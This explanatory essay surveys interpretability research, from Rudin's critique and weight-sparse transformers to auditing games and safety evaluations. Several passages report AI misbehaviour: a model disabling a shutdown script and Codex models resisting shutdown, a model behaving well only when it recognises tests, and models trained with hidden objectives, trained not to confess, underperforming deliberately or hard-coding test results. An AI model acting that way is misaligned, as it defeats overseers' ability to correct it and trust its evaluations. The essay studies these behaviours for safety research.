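Cynthia Rudin objects more broadly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, and that any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant facing a bail decision can't tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

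One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. Because age and race are correlated in the data, a poor fit for age could make race look important even if COMPAS didn't use race. She recommends building interpretable models from the start, and points out that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

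A local explanation can escape Rudin's dilemma, because it can match a model perfectly near one input without being able to replace it elsewhere. However, the user has to know that their input falls within the range where the explanation holds. Rudin's alternative is also limited, because it requires an interpretable model that performs about as well as the original. A few rules may be enough to match COMPAS, but nobody has a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the position that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people.

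### Training a language model to be simpler

The closest thing to Rudin's proposal for language models is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

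They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, roughly the loss from giving the right token a probability of 86% every time. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean over the training text. The original test of the indirect object circuit was less strict because it used means from the same sentence templates.

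At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so the circuit completely explains how the model does this task without explaining everything those nodes do.

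Gao and colleagues used the circuit for closing lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 100 give 0.02. A long enough nested list should therefore make the model write only one closing bracket, and extra open brackets in a comment should make it write two after a simple list. Both predictions were right for the full model as well as the circuit. Long lists also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability.

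These predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the mechanism to work out where the model would fail. But they interpreted only three tasks by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Even the account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

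Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the ability of frontier models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability. However, the team has had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

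They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside small networks called bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and MLP. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. Changing the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results are promising, but come from two tasks on a four-layer model. They show that the sparse model can guide an intervention on the dense one, but not that the two models use the same circuit.

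*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models. If this holds up, researchers may be able to explain parts of a sparse model without first choosing a task.

### Judging methods by tasks or by understanding

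In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, explained why complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. The team doubts that methods like weight sparsity will become efficient enough for frontier models. It also cited the persistent errors of sparse dictionaries, backup components that hide the effect of an ablation, and the long chains of reasoning and tool use in current models.

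The Google DeepMind team calls its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Each project should have a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. For example, the goal might be to find hidden aims in future systems, and the task might be to find an aim that other researchers have planted in a current one. The team also wants to judge ambitious methods by what they achieve on tasks rather than by their approximation error.

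This view comes partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers compared autoencoders by their sparsity and reconstruction error, but didn't know how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. They say they learned far more by testing whether the features helped with something, though the results were often disappointing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that objective tasks protect researchers from fooling themselves, and that a finding can be true without being useful.

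The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't have to look inside the model. But in follow-up work by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

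Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will discourage research with no obvious use. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice, where lenses were already used in spectacles and spyglasses. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, but doing so changed astronomy. One reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends setting a time limit on such work and then looking for a task that can test the result.

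*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this work has to meet the extra demands of interpretability, yet competes with simpler methods that don't. It warns that the methods that remain in use will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a fair warning about incentives, but if the goal is only to improve the score and a simpler method does it better, there is little reason to prefer one that uses the model's internals.

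Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". The detector could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception. A task score is usually an average over test cases, so it has the same weakness as other average-case measures.

Gao and colleagues still aim to understand a model's computations fully. Supporters of this goal argue that researchers often can't distinguish between important hypotheses from outputs alone, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. They also think a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. They argue that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and measure how much performance falls.

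Critics reply that a large model contains far more detail than anyone could hold in their head. Looking up only the relevant details wouldn't fully solve this, because another part of the model might contain an exception. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

Much of this disagreement is about which claims researchers need to make. Tasks are a good way to test whether a mechanism exists or an intervention works over a known range, but they can't show that a model will never deceive anyone. Full understanding might show that, but researchers have so far achieved it only for very small models or narrow tasks. It is therefore hard to justify waiting for it before using partial methods on current systems.

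### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. The team that failed had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. Google DeepMind points out that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, which teams could find with what amounted to a sophisticated text search, so the result doesn't show that interpretability made the difference. In another game, access to models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

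Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering every user. They taught each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

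| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically sampled user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write varied prompts, and none of them used the target's internals. The five tools that used internal activations helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They changed it by less than one percentage point on models that had the same training against confession but had learned from conversations, and lowered it by 3 to 4 points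 on models with the stronger training.

Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. In one set of 16 attempts, the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation once by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had found features related to regulation, which prompted the investigator to ask about regulation. But two of the tools that only sampled the model's outputs succeeded 15 times on the same model.

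Finding relevant features doesn't always lead to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have made more use of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into a model, and such behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that emerge on their own.

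### Predicting behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested similar tools on behaviours that arose naturally, including Gemma's mistake about randomNum. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited each prompt to find out what caused the behaviour. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15.

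Opus could also send up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools tested were a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of them improved Opus's predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3 8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

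The tools affected the predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. A tool can therefore describe what a model represents without explaining why the model gave its answer.

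This result doesn't apply to every internal method. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow Opus to steer the model or patch its activations, because Opus could then have approximated the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. They also didn't test attribution graphs. Testing them would be useful because their edges supply the kind of link that the other tools usually omitted.

### Internal readouts in safety evaluations

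Developers have also used interpretability methods to check their own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind attributed this to Sonnet becoming much better at recognising tests and deliberately behaving well in them. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being in a test from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

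The researchers had calculated this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of Sonnet was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that a perfect score didn't mean good behaviour in all circumstances. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use, because the tests were artificial and the intervention only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. The direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, which could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check.

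Anthropic later used the Jacobian lens for the same purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety tests, and that removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. The lens was also applied to two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. These examples show that the lens can reveal hidden reasoning, but they don't establish how often it misses such reasoning.

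*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured this more directly, using a model built to recognise tests without mentioning it. The researchers used the lens just before each reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. The scores below give the probability that the lens ranks a random case with the marker above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance:

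| Benchmark | Anthropic's readout | Readout with a longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's readout was barely better than chance overall. The longer word list did considerably better, so the activations contained information that the original readout missed, but it was still close to chance on one of the four benchmarks. If words like "fake" don't appear in the lens, that is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't think it is in a test.
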